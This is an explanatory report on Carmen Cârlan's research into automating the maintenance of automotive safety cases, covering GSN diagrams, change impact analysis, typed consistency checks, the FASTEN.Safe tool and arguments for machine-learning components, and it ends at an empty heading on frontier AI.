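# Carmen Cârlan's work on checkable safety arguments and automated consistency checking

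## Safety cases and why they go out of date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Some papers say "assurance case", a wider term that also covers arguments about security and other properties. Standards for cars, railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft require or recommend a safety case (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, *Safety Case Maintenance*, 2021). The argument describes the system as it was when engineers finished writing it. When the design later changes, someone discovers a new hazard, or a test gives a different result, engineers have to work out which parts of the argument still hold, mostly by hand. Carmen Cârlan, a researcher in Munich who has worked mainly on cars, has tried to automate part of this work, and others have since reused some of that groundwork in safety cases for frontier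 AI.

### How a safety argument looks on paper

Safety cases began as long text documents, which made it hard to see what depended on what. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws the argument as a diagram instead. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, now maintains the notation's definition. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has six core kinds of element. A safety case for an electric parking brake, invented here as an example, needs all six. The brake's engineers know of two hazards: it may release by itself on a slope (H1), or it may engage while the car is moving fast (H2). To address H2, they have written a software requirement, R7, that the brake must ignore its switch above 5 km/h.

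| Element | Shape | Text in the example | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The parking brake is acceptably safe in everyday driving | Top |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in the hazard list | Under G1 |
| Context C1 | Rounded box | Hazard list for the parking brake | Beside S1 |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked A | The hazard list is complete | Beside S1 |
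| Justification J1 | Oval marked J | The assessor accepted this form of argument for earlier brakes | Beside S1 |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The brake does not release on a slope without a command | Under S1 |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The brake software satisfies requirement R7 | Under S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Fault tree for H1 | Under G2 |
| Solution Sn2 | Circle | Test report for R7 | Under G3 |

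Goals are claims, and solutions are references to evidence, such as a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause a hazard. Solid arrows mean "supported by" and run from G1 down through the strategy and the two sub-claims to the evidence. Hollow arrows mean "in context of" and link the strategy to its context, assumption and justification. Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and everything below it, so C1 and A1 also apply to G2, G3 and their evidence. A justification applies only to its own element.

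Sn2 contains only the name of the test report, not the report itself or any statement of its findings. SCSC states that GSN only documents an argument somebody has asserted, and that drawing the diagram does not establish that the argument is true, so a well-formed diagram can still be wrong.

### How a change breaks the argument

Suppose the engineers learn that a brake that does not fully release can overheat on a long drive and start a fire. They add this to the hazard list as H3 but do not update the safety case. S1 still reads "argue over each hazard in the hazard list", yet it has only two sub-claims for three hazards. G2 and G3 are still true, but G1 is no longer supported, because nothing in the argument deals with the fire and assumption A1 has turned out to be false.

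Or suppose the software team deletes R7 because another control unit has taken over the speed check. G3 now refers to a requirement that no longer exists. The car may be as safe as before, but the argument no longer shows this, because the test report covers a requirement the brake software no longer has to meet.

A stale test result is harder to spot, because the report is still in the same place and has the right title. The supplier ships version 2.4 of the brake software, but the report behind Sn2 records a pass on version 2.3. Whether that report still counts as evidence for G3 depends on what the supplier changed. A corrected comment in the source code does no harm, but a new routine for reading the car's speed probably means testing again.

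Some changes come from outside the engineering team. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), Kelly and McDermid give the example of the aviation rule on thrust reversers that followed the Lauda Air accident, in which a reverser deployed in flight. They also mention Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors, whose operators wanted to run them for longer than the original safety arguments had assumed. In their view, even a system that nobody alters will eventually need a revised safety case. Engineers write the first version before the system goes into service, so it relies on predicted failure rates, which operating experience then confirms or contradicts.

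### Finding the damage and repairing it

To maintain a safety case, engineers first work out which parts a change affects (change impact analysis), then update those parts. Kelly and McDermid call these steps the damage phase and the recovery phase, and expect engineers to repeat both, because a repair, such as a design change, can damage another part of the argument.

In the damage phase, an engineer notices a change that might matter, finds the GSN element it affects, puts a cross over that element and follows the arrows. A change to a goal, strategy or solution calls into question its links to the elements it supports, the elements that support it, and its context. A change to a context element spreads further, calling into question every element the context is attached to and everything below those elements. The engineer then applies the ordinary rules to each of these to trace further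 effects.

In the parking brake example, the old test report has a limited effect. The cross goes on Sn2, and G3, S1 and G1 above it come into doubt. The new hazard affects more of the diagram because it changes C1, the hazard list, which applies to the strategy and everything beneath it. The rules therefore flag all six goals, strategies and solutions, although the only actual problem is one missing branch. G2, G3 and their two pieces of evidence are as good as before.

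Kelly and McDermid draw two distinctions that Cârlan's later work depends on. The first is between elements that a change hits directly and those it reaches only indirectly, through what they call the "ripple effect". With the stale report, the change hits Sn2 directly and G3, S1 and G1 indirectly. The second is between elements that a change possibly affects and those it actually affects. Following the arrows gives only the possible effects. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that this is pessimistic, so an engineer must then decide whether the change really matters at each flagged element. A flagged element that the change did not invalidate is a false alarm. In the parking brake example, four of the six elements flagged by the new hazard are false alarms.

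The two distinctions are independent. An element hit directly can still be a false alarm. For example, Sn2 is a false alarm if the supplier only corrected a comment.

Kelly and McDermid's worked example is the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which has to respond within 5 seconds. Two pieces of evidence support that claim: a static analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. Then someone finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The flaw undermines the analysis results and the 2.7-second claim based on them, and it may also affect the 5-second claim. The test results are still valid and well within the limit, so an engineer could decide to accept a weaker argument for a while. Kelly and McDermid recommend running the analysis again on a corrected tool. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would restate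 the 2.7-second claim, leave the claim about the method of analysis unchanged, and cite the new results as evidence. The engineer would also have to check that an old assumption about instruction timings still holds for the second analysis.

This is an illustration, and the paper has no figures on how many false alarms the rules produce in a real safety case or how long engineers take to clear them. The example does show where human judgement is needed, because an engineer can't tell from the arrows that 2.4 seconds of measured response is enough to support the claim alone. Kelly and McDermid built their rules into a program, the Safety Argument Manager, and considered tool support vital for anything beyond a trivial example. But they also held that assessing the impact of a change "cannot be performed mechanically", so their program prompts the engineer, who makes the decision.

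Two things suggest they were right about ordinary GSN. The text in each box is plain English, so a program can detect that an arrow runs from G3 to Sn2 but can't determine what R7 is or whether it still exists. The diagram also leaves out many dependencies, and Kelly and McDermid list this among the limits of their method. For example, a fault tree often takes its failure rates from a separate analysis of component failures, but the goal structure has no arrow between the two. If the component analysis changes, the rules can't help until an engineer recognizes that the fault tree is now suspect.

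Software can avoid some false alarms without understanding the text. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), which deals with automated driving systems, keeps the distinction between direct and indirect effects. The software first re-runs the checks behind the directly affected goals. If the results are unchanged, it may not need to re-run the checks for the indirectly affected goals. This helps when a program can regenerate the evidence, but less when the evidence is a fault tree that an engineer drew by hand.

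### What the standards require

Two standards matter most for cars. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning safety when their electrical and electronic systems malfunction. UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision.

In ISO 26262, the safety case is one of many work products, which are the documents and models that safety engineering produces, such as hazard lists, requirements and test reports. The safety case compiles the other work products as evidence. According to Cârlan and colleagues, Part 10 of the standard recommends keeping the safety case consistent with them. Part 8 of the 2018 edition (ISO, 2018) contains requirements for change management. UL 4600 is more specific about when to maintain the safety case. It requires maintenance after any change to the system's design and after changes to its intended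 operating environment, and it strongly recommends tools for the impact analysis.

Both standards call for an impact analysis followed by an update. Cârlan and colleagues found that neither standard, nor any in another domain, offers a concrete technique for carrying out these steps. *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016) had already criticized the earlier edition of ISO 26262 for giving no practical guidance on developing a safety case or evaluating its argument. UL 4600 deliberately omits such techniques. UL's scope statement presents the standard as criteria for judging a safety case and leaves companies free to choose most of their methods.

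The 2021 finding applies to the editions in force at the time. UL 4600 has since had a second edition in 2022 and a third in March 2023. The third edition added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced that month in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, has the status "to be revised".

Without a prescribed technique, engineers check a safety case by reading through it. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) describe how developers decide whether the evidence still supports the claims, check that the argument covers new or updated safety requirements, and go through its logic by hand. In 2021, Cârlan and colleagues still called the process manual, error-prone and expensive. They also link badly managed changes to past accidents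 and to recalls in the United States, but they cite only one published analysis of a crash and a blog post on dangerous automotive software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also describes the work as manual, but takes this description from Cârlan and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence.

### Cârlan's part in this

Cârlan proposed giving some GSN elements a fixed meaning and linking them to the engineering models they refer to, so that a program could compare the two. She developed the idea as a researcher in the model-based systems engineering group at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and as a doctoral student at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she had graduated in 2015. Her web page names Alexander Pretschner as her supervisor and Barbara Gallina, of Mälardalen University in Sweden, as her second supervisor.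 Her dissertation, *Checkable Safety Arguments*, appears under 2025 in TUM's *Dissertations at the Chair for Software & Systems Engineering*. Sahu and Carlan (she sometimes drops the accent) were at the Munich office of the company Edge Case Research when they wrote *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024).

Tim Kelly, of Kelly and McDermid, was a co-author on two of her early papers. The main ones on safety cases, with dates from fortiss' *Carmen Cârlan*, are these:

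- 2013: *Model-Based Safety Cases in AutoFOCUS3*, with Kelly and Sebastian Voss
- 2017: *ExplicitCase*, with four co-authors, and *Living Safety Arguments for Open Systems*, alone
- September 2020: *FASTEN.Safe*, with Daniel Ratiu, and *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, with Ernest Wozniak and others
- October 2020: *Checkable Safety Cases*, with Daniel Petrișor, Gallina and Hannes Schoenhaar
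- November 2020: a paper on change impact analysis and safety case patterns (reusable templates for arguments), with Gallina
- June 2021: *CyberGSN*, with Tewodros Beyene
- August 2021: *Safety Case Maintenance*, the literature review, with Gallina and Liana Soima

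## Claims that software can check: the definitions

In *Checkable Safety Cases*, a workshop paper from October 2020, Cârlan and colleagues define what a program needs in order to compare a safety argument with engineering models. They treat the argument as a mathematical graph and add information to some of its elements. An engineering model is a work product structured so that software can read it, such as a hazard list with a separate entry for each hazard.

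### The argument as a graph

The graph has an earlier source. Denney and Pai (2013), in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, wanted a program to fill in argument templates from tables of data, so they needed an exact definition of an argument. They define a fragment of a safety case as ⟨N, l, t, →⟩:

- N is the set of nodes, one for each box in the diagram.
- l gives each node a type: strategy (s), goal (g), evidence (e), assumption (a), justification (j) or context (c).
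- t gives each node its contents, such as the text of a claim.
- → is the set of connectors, each leading from one node to another.

"Evidence" here means what GSN calls a solution. The parking brake argument has nine nodes and eight connectors. Its strategy S1 has type s, written l(S1) = s, and the connector G1 → S1 means that the strategy supports the top goal. The definition uses one kind of connector for both kinds of GSN arrow.

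The connectors must form a directed acyclic graph: someone who follows them from a node never arrives back at that node. Otherwise a claim could support itself. Four more rules limit the structure:

1. The node at the top is a goal.
2. Connectors leave only goals and strategies.
3. A goal does not connect directly to another goal.
4. A strategy does not connect directly to another strategy or to evidence.

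The ban on goal-to-goal connectors is stricter than GSN itself, since SCSC allows one goal to support another directly. An engineer whose diagram links two goals directly has to insert a strategy between them before the definition applies.

Cârlan and colleagues needed a formal definition to specify their algorithms, and they chose GSN over other notations because it already had one. The definition's four rules cover only the structure of an argument. If the parking brake's engineers add the fire hazard H3 to their list without updating the diagram, the diagram still satisfies them all.

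### Typed elements and their links

In Denney and Pai's definition, a node has one of six types. Cârlan and colleagues add new types for claims and argument steps that recur in many safety cases. They call an element of one of these new types a "specialized construct"; this report uses the shorter term "typed element". Each typed element has a fixed meaning and a slot for a link to a particular kind of engineering model.

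An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate. A model checker is a program that tests whether a formal model of a system satisfies a formally stated property.

| Typed element | GSN kind | Meaning | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard Mitigation | Goal | The design mitigates the risk from this hazard | One hazard |
| Argument over Hazards | Strategy | Argue over each hazard in this list | A hazard list |
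| Requirement Satisfaction | Goal | The system satisfies this requirement | One requirement |
| Argument over Requirements | Strategy | Argue over each requirement in this list | A list of requirements |
| ODD Assumptions | Assumption | The system operates in the expected conditions | Requirements that describe the ODD |
| Model-checking Evidence | Solution | A model checker tested the design against the requirement | A verification result |

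The engineering models have a fixed form too. A hazard is an entry with an identifier, a description, ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, and an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The ASIL is the ISO 26262 grade for how strict the safety measures must be, from A (lowest) to D (highest). A safety requirement has an identifier, a text, an author, an ASIL and traces, which record the hazards or the higher-level requirement it comes from. An architecture model consists of components and the named channels between them.

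An element's type also limits which elements may support it. For example, only goals that refer to a hazard can support an Argument over Hazards strategy. The parking brake argument would break this rule, because G3, a claim about requirement R7, sits directly under the strategy about hazards. The engineers would have to put a goal there stating that the design mitigates H2, and move G3 further down.

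The restriction makes the argument predictable enough for a program to check. Suppose the engineers have rebuilt the brake argument this way and then add H3 to the hazard list. The program looks under the strategy for a goal linked to each hazard on the list and reports that H3 has none. Kelly and McDermid's rules flagged six elements for the same change.

A checkable safety case can combine fragments built from typed elements with ordinary free-text fragments, so engineers don't have to convert the whole case. People still review the free text by hand.

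### Seven criteria for consistency

Cârlan and colleagues list seven general criteria for agreement between the argument and the engineering models. They say that reference existence, trace correctness and argument completeness each support an objective of the confirmation review in ISO 26262, and that the criterion for ASILs follows Part 9 of the standard.

| Criterion | What must hold | Automated in 2020? |
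|---|---|---|
| Reference existence | Every model element that the argument refers to still exists | Yes |
| Trace correctness | Support between claims matches the traces in the models | Yes |
| Argument completeness | The argument covers every hazard or requirement in the list | Yes |
| Refinement correctness | A more detailed model still satisfies the more abstract one after a change | Yes, by repeating the verification |
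| ASIL decomposition | The ASILs of derived requirements follow the standard's rules | Yes |
| ODD assumptions | The system is safe in the assumed conditions and recognizes when it leaves them | No |
| Up-to-date evidence | The evidence reflects the current system and its assumed operating conditions | In part, for results of formal verification |

For evidence that people produce by hand, such as a review, the authors suggest comparing timestamps. That check is not among the five types of automation they report, which cover these changes:

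- deleting any model element
- adding a hazard or requirement
- modifying a system-level requirement or the design
- modifying an ASIL
- modifying a trace

The ODD check was future work. It would have two parts, because someone must reassess safety when the engineers change the ODD, and the car must also detect, while driving, when conditions fall outside it.

None of the five automated checks covers the rewording of a hazard, even though, according to the paper, a Hazard Mitigation goal becomes inconsistent when someone modifies its hazard. For example, if the parking brake's engineers widened H1 from "may release on a slope" to "may release on any surface", the goal's link to H1 would remain intact.

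### A car that handles intersections

The worked example is a driver assistance system that takes a car through urban intersections. The driver can switch it on only while the car is stationary, and activates it when approaching an intersection by indicating an exit. The system steers and controls the speed until the car has left the intersection, then prompts the driver to take over. It uses lidar, radar and cameras, and can use data from smart intersections.

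One of its two safety goals, SG02, requires the system to detect vulnerable road users and the geometry and topology of the road, among other things. "Safety goal" is ISO 26262's term for a top-level safety requirement, so SG02 is an entry in a requirements model, not a GSN goal. SG02 has ASIL D, and the engineers derived more specific requirements from it, with numbers beginning FSR02.

The top element of the checkable fragment is a Requirement Satisfaction goal linked to SG02, with an ODD Assumptions element beside it. Below the goal, an Argument over Requirements strategy links to the list of derived requirements. Each requirement should have its own Requirement Satisfaction goal under the strategy, and Model-checking Evidence can support each of these goals. Cârlan and colleagues then make five changes to the models.

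**Deleting a requirement.** FSR02.3 required the system to detect small objects and potholes that could affect the car's motion if it drove over them. The engineers deleted the requirement because this detection hindered the system's performance. The goal that claimed FSR02.3 was satisfied then had an empty link, which the reference check reported as broken.

The warning concerns only the link, not whether the car can safely ignore potholes. If an engineer also deleted the orphaned goal, the reference, completeness and trace checks would all pass.

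**Adding a requirement.** The engineers decide to use cameras for short-range sensing and add FSR02.12 to the list. The completeness check applies to a strategy *str* of the type Argument over Requirements, with a link to the list *reqList*:

∀ req ∈ reqList: ∃ g such that str → g ∧ l(g) = requirementSatisfaction ∧ g.association = req

In words, every requirement in the list must have a goal *g* that is directly under the strategy, has the type Requirement Satisfaction, and links to that requirement. No goal links to FSR02.12, so the check reports that the argument does not cover that requirement.

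The formula requires a goal but no evidence beneath it. An engineer could therefore clear the warning by adding an empty goal for FSR02.12.

**Adding a requirement that belongs elsewhere.** Someone adds FSR01.1 to the same list, but it does not trace to SG02, so it can't contribute to the argument that the system satisfies SG02. The trace check compares each requirement's recorded parent, *reqTrace*, with the requirement linked to the goal above the strategy:

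∀ req ∈ reqList: req.reqTrace = g.association, where g → str ∧ l(g) = requirementSatisfaction

Every requirement in the list must trace to the requirement that the argument is meant to establish. The completeness check would also flag FSR01.1 until it had a goal, but adding one would not satisfy the trace check. The engineer has to move FSR01.1 or correct its trace.

The paper's printed formula gives *g* the type hazardMitigation, but the paper's prose describes a Requirement Satisfaction goal. The version above follows the prose. In the printed version, the two sides could never be equal, because a Hazard Mitigation goal links to a hazard while *reqTrace* gives a requirement.

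Even the corrected formula may be too strict, because it gives each requirement a single parent. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that several safety goals may share one functional safety requirement. Read literally, the formula would raise a false alarm for a shared requirement under all but one of its safety goals. A tool could avoid this by testing whether SG02 is among the requirement's parents.

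**Getting an ASIL wrong.** A derived requirement normally inherits the highest ASIL among its parents. ASIL decomposition can lower it if the derived requirements are redundant, meaning that each can satisfy the parent by itself, and sufficiently independent of one another, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) adds that if engineers can't assign the requirements to sufficiently independent parts of the system, they keep the original ASIL.

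The intersection system splits ASIL D across three sensor components, each graded B(D), where the letter in brackets is the original ASIL. In the example, the check reports that FSR02.9 and the other requirements at its level do not correctly decompose the ASIL of SG02.

The paper gives this check a function, *correctASILDecomposition*, but does not state its rules. The function takes a hazard or parent requirement and a list of derived requirements. Neither input records which component implements which requirement, so the function as defined cannot test independence. If the lidar and the radar shared a power supply, for instance, the grades could look correct even though one fault would disable both sensors.

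If an engineer rewords requirement FSR02.9, changing "medium range zone" to "long range zone", the old verification result may no longer apply, because the two zones need different sensing capabilities. The refinement check marks the result as outdated, and someone must verify the architecture against the new text. Each Model-checking Evidence element records both whether the verification succeeded and whether the result is current, so that an outdated pass isn't mistaken for a current one.

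Any change to the requirement's text triggers the check, even a corrected spelling mistake, so the program doesn't need to interpret "long range". Cârlan and colleagues write that their checks identify only the elements a change actually affects. That is fair for a broken link or a missing goal, where the argument and the model plainly disagree, but an outdated verification result may still be correct, and confirming it requires running the model checker again. They planned to study which changes don't require a new run.

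The warnings also usually suggest where to start the repair, because a typed check reports the kind of problem it found, such as a requirement with no goal or an incorrect ASIL decomposition.

### What passing the checks guarantees

If a fragment passes, its links lead to entries that exist, its goals cover every entry in the linked lists, and its structure matches the traces in the models. The argument then agrees with the models, though both may still describe the car incorrectly.

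A completeness check would have passed before anyone added H3 to the parking brake's hazard list, because the argument covered every hazard then on the list. Typed elements don't help check assumption A1, that the list is complete. SCSC defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, and its example, that all credible hazards have been identified, is almost the same as A1.

The models can also differ from the real system. If a supplier ships new brake software and nobody updates the design model, no check runs and the old evidence still counts as current. A model checker has the same limitation because it tests only the model.

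On a project poster, Cârlan and colleagues define an up-to-date safety case as one that is correct, complete and consistent with the other work products. The 2020 checks mainly test consistency. They test completeness only against lists that engineers supply, and correctness still depends largely on people's judgement.

### Obstacles in practice

The method assumes that every safety work product exists as a model. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that many companies, especially those with older systems, keep theirs as plain text. They suggest that future work could generate models from existing documents. Someone would presumably have to check those models, because a hazard lost in the conversion would be missing from the list the completeness check uses.

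The data is also scattered across different tools, some with no open interface. The authors point to Open Services for Lifecycle Collaboration, an existing effort to connect such tools. Their last concern is tool qualification, the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool in safety work. A faulty checker could miss a broken claim, and engineers who trusted it might not look for one themselves.

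Automation is possible only for changes where engineers can formalize both the claim and the work product. The authors therefore expect fast development cycles to allow only a limited set of changes. They describe changes to the operating context as usually undesirable because they affect the entire argument.

### Argument patterns and CyberGSN

The next month, in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis*, Cârlan and Gallina (2020) addressed changes to the operating context. They expect such changes to be frequent in connected cars, which will have to work with new kinds of partner systems. They extended existing argument patterns to refer to all the work products of the safety lifecycle and to state which properties of the operating context engineers expect to change. They eventually wanted software to use the safety case to find every work product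 affected by such a change. They tried the patterns on a simplified airbag system, which shows that engineers can build an argument from them but doesn't show that the analysis would find every affected work product.

Beyene and Cârlan (2021) designed CyberGSN for safety cases that several organizations write together. Common notations cannot express who is responsible for which part. CyberGSN, a language based on formal logic, includes the party responsible for each part, called an "entity", so that each entity can digitally sign its own part. They also intended the language to support the automated creation and maintenance of safety cases.

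A later project at fortiss, again with Gallina, formalized the whole notation. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the current GSN standard into 468 logical statements and 58 rules. One rule makes any element invalid if it depends on an invalid assumption. The rules do not spread validity in the same way, so a valid assumption never makes a claim valid by itself. In the parking brake example, marking A1 as invalid would make strategy S1 invalid, but an engineer would first have to discover that the hazard list was incomplete.

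## Demonstrations: an airbag, a pedestrian detector and frontier AI

Cârlan's group built two tools for linking safety arguments to engineering models. The older one, ExplicitCase, is an open-source safety case editor inside AutoFOCUS3, a program for designing embedded software. Cârlan, Barner and colleagues (*ExplicitCase*, 2017) wanted it to bring safety experts, who manage the argument, closer to the technical experts, who know more about the hazards. According to fortiss' help text, an engineer can link a whole GSN element, or a single word in a claim, to an item in the design. Cârlan and colleagues evaluated the tool on one project use case and thank two people at IK4-IKERLAN for feedback on applying it in DREAMS, an EU-funded project. Nigam, Tsalidis and colleagues, including Cârlan (*ExplicitCase*, 2019), then added typed patterns and proposed automatic support for detecting how a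 change in a design model affects the argument.

Cârlan and Ratiu (2020) built the newer tool, FASTEN.Safe, on FASTEN, an open-source research environment for specifying safety-critical systems. Engineers write the hazard list, requirements, architecture and argument in the same program. This avoids the problem of data scattered across tools with no open interface, but only for teams willing to move their work into FASTEN.

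### An airbag with two missing claims

The example is a car airbag with three components: a sensor that detects collisions, a link that carries the sensor's messages, and a device that contains the controller. Requirement FR_01 describes the airbag's purpose, which is to slow an occupant's motion as evenly as possible in a crash. Requirement SR_01, which helps mitigate hazard H1, allows the airbag to inflate only after a collision. The design needs both, since an airbag that never inflates would satisfy SR_01.

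Some of FASTEN.Safe's checks need only the argument. Published argument patterns come with instructions for filling them in, but an engineer working by hand can ignore those instructions. FASTEN.Safe enforces the instructions by using typed elements that restrict what an engineer can connect.

Other checks compare the argument with the models. The airbag's hazard list includes H3 and H4, but the argument has no goal for either, so the tool displays an error. A similar check on the architecture requires the argument to claim that each direct component of the airbag is implemented correctly. If the engineers added a second sensor, the argument would be incomplete until they added a claim about it.

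The completeness check flagged the missing goals, so it works in a running tool, but this is weak evidence of its value because anyone reading such a short hazard list would probably notice the gap. The check should help more with a list of several hundred hazards that changes every week, but Cârlan and Ratiu do not report a trial on that scale.

### Testing the claims themselves

An argument can have the right structure and match the models even when the design is unsafe. FASTEN.Safe therefore also uses the model checker NuSMV to test some of the claims.

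To make this possible, engineers give each component an assume-guarantee contract of the form A → G. If the component's surroundings satisfy the assumption A, the component provides the guarantee G. Cârlan and Ratiu write the contracts in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. FR_01 and SR_01 become guarantees in the contract for the whole airbag. That contract's assumption describes the failures the airbag has to tolerate, such as corrupted or deleted messages.

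The argument that the airbag satisfies its contract then has three branches, each with its own check. The failures in the last column are invented examples.

| Check | What must hold | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The components' contracts do not weaken the airbag's guarantee, and the airbag's assumption is strong enough to satisfy theirs | The controller's contract lets it inflate the bag on any message, even without a collision |
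| Compatibility | The components' contracts are consistent when combined | The controller assumes that every message arrives, but the link guarantees only to report lost ones |
| Implementation | Each component satisfies its own contract | The contract forbids inflation after a corrupted message, but the controller's design allows it |

If a component has its own parts, the engineer can repeat the same argument one level down. At the lowest level, NuSMV checks whether a formal model of the component satisfies A → G. This division should also limit the work after a change. If the engineers redesign the controller but keep its contract, they need to repeat the controller's implementation check, but the contracts of the sensor and the link still fit together.

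An engineer can start NuSMV from the strategy element in the diagram. The tool writes the results into the solution elements under the three goals and shows an error in the editor if a verification fails. As in the intersection example, it marks a result as outdated when someone changes the formal model or the claim.

A successful verification applies only to the formal version of a requirement, which may be narrower than the English one. LTL can express that the bag inflates after a collision, but it has no obvious way to express "as evenly as possible". Someone still has to judge whether the formula is close enough to FR_01, which NuSMV can't do. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) reduces the formal expertise needed to translate requirements into logic. Engineers enter requirements for a robot's software into templates, and a program generates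 the formal assertions. The program then adds the results of model checking or theorem proving to the assurance case. The engineer must still choose a template that matches the intended meaning.

### What practitioners said about FASTEN.Safe

Cârlan and Ratiu collected feedback from safety engineers who had used FASTEN.Safe in automotive projects. The engineers most valued the immediate warning when the argument and the models no longer match, and the option of starting verification from the argument. They thought the approach could, in the longer term, make safety cases part of a continuous delivery pipeline, in which a company tests and releases software changes in quick succession.

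This evidence is thin: Cârlan and Ratiu call the experience preliminary, and they don't report the number of participants, any measured savings in time or cost, or a comparison with engineers who maintained a safety case by hand. The two benefits are also features that the tool's designers set out to provide. Immediate warnings are useful only if they are usually right, and Cârlan and Ratiu don't report how many false alarms the tool raised or how many problems it missed. The paper does show that some practitioners could use the tool and saw a purpose in it.

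The typed elements were enough to express three argument patterns from the literature. The authors still planned to use the tool in real-world projects. fortiss' *Fasten*, an undated project page, describes FASTEN as a research prototype with functions at technology readiness levels 4 to 6. Level 4 means validated in a laboratory, and level 6 means demonstrated in an industrially relevant environment. The page doesn't give a separate level for the safety case checks.

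### A pedestrian detector

Machine learning makes it harder to decide what to link. An engineer can usually trace a requirement for conventional software to the code that implements it. Gauerhof (2024) explains in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that a neural network has no such code, because its learned patterns are embedded in its numerical weights. Gauerhof, who worked on pedestrian detection, instead proposes explicit links between the requirements, the data and the other work products. If a requirement changes, engineers can then find data that has become outdated or insufficient.

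*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022), by Cârlan, Gauerhof, Barbara Gallina and Simon Burton, deals with arguments that the data used to develop a component is sufficient. It presents a semi-automated method for assessing how such an argument is affected by a change in the component's input space, the range of inputs it may have to process. The method analyses the effects on other work products, such as datasets and performance requirements, both qualitatively and quantitatively, and recommends to the safety engineer how to handle them. Cârlan and her colleagues implemented it in FASTEN and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for an automated driving system.

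Gauerhof's thesis gives an example of such a change. Engineers may discover late that a pedestrian's pose strongly affects how well the detector works. They should then add pose to the operational design domain and check how this affects the safety argument. If the detector often misses crouching people, the engineers would need to know how many training and test images show people crouching, and whether the detector meets its performance requirement for them. The public dataset Gauerhof used to train a pedestrian detector has about 82,000 images from 346 video clips, but even a dataset of that size could contain very few crouching pedestrians.

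This goes beyond the airbag checks, where a hazard either has a goal or doesn't. Dataset sufficiency is a matter of degree, so even with a precise count, the engineer must still decide how many images are enough. The study's abstract describes the identification of impacts as accurate, but the evidence it presents is a demonstration on one component, with no rate of false alarms or missed impacts. Gauerhof's thesis, submitted two months before the study appeared, discusses change impact analysis under future research.

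### Evidence as formulas

Burton also co-authored *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan et al., 2022), which takes a different approach. It considers a driverless factory vehicle that uses machine learning on camera images for emergency braking. A safety argument that holds in one factory may fail in another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

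Where Cârlan gives the elements of an argument fixed types, Cheng and colleagues turn the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the diagram into metrics or logical formulas. Their main example begins with the claim that a false detection affects only performance, not safety. The claim sounds reasonable until one considers a second vehicle following close behind. Slightly rewritten, their formula is:

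∀t: (d(t) ≥ d_B ∧ FP(t) ∧ detected(t)) → ∀t′ ∈ [t, t + t_B]: d(t′) > 0

Here d(t) is the distance to the vehicle behind at time t, and d_B is that vehicle's maximum braking distance. FP(t) means the machine-learning component has detected an object that isn't there, and detected(t) means the combined sensor data also indicates an object close ahead. The front vehicle needs at most time t_B to stop. In words, if the rear vehicle stays at least its maximum braking distance behind, it will not hit the front vehicle when a false detection makes the front vehicle brake.

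The authors attach semantic tags to each formula, such as "braking distance", "rear-agent" and "false positive", and store them in a database. When something changes, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the software highlights the evidence to reconsider. It can also recalculate simple formulas automatically. A higher camera frame rate, for example, only shortens the distance the vehicle travels before stopping, so it doesn't weaken the argument.

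What happens next depends on the damage:

- If all the evidence remains valid, the engineer updates the stored parameters. The authors suggest repeating some of the tests as well, because the argument may have gaps.
- If some evidence has become invalid, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data.
- If the argument's structure no longer fits, people probably have to revise it. This would happen if the component switched from detecting objects to classifying every pixel of the image, because the possible errors would be different.

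Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that displays the argument and colours invalid evidence red. They present it as a validation of the concept and report no measurements of how well it finds the effects of changes.

Automatic evaluation of this formula could miss a hazard. Suppose vehicles in the new factory follow one another at less than their braking distance. The condition d(t) ≥ d_B is then false, and in logic an implication with a false condition counts as true. Software that evaluated only the whole formula would leave the evidence marked as valid, although a false detection could now cause a collision. To catch this, the software would have to test the condition separately. The authors say they simplified the formula substantially, so a full version might include such a test.

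Searching by tag has a similar weakness. A wet floor lengthens braking distances, but an engineer who searched for "floor" would not find this formula, because none of its tags refer to floors.

The approach also concentrates on evidence and assumptions already in the argument. In the airbag example, H3 and H4 had neither, so it would have had nothing to colour red. FASTEN.Safe found the gap by comparing the argument with the hazard list, but that comparison can't detect that a vehicle's braking distance has become too long. A formula can, so a maintenance tool for machine learning would probably need both kinds of check.

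### Reuse for frontier AI

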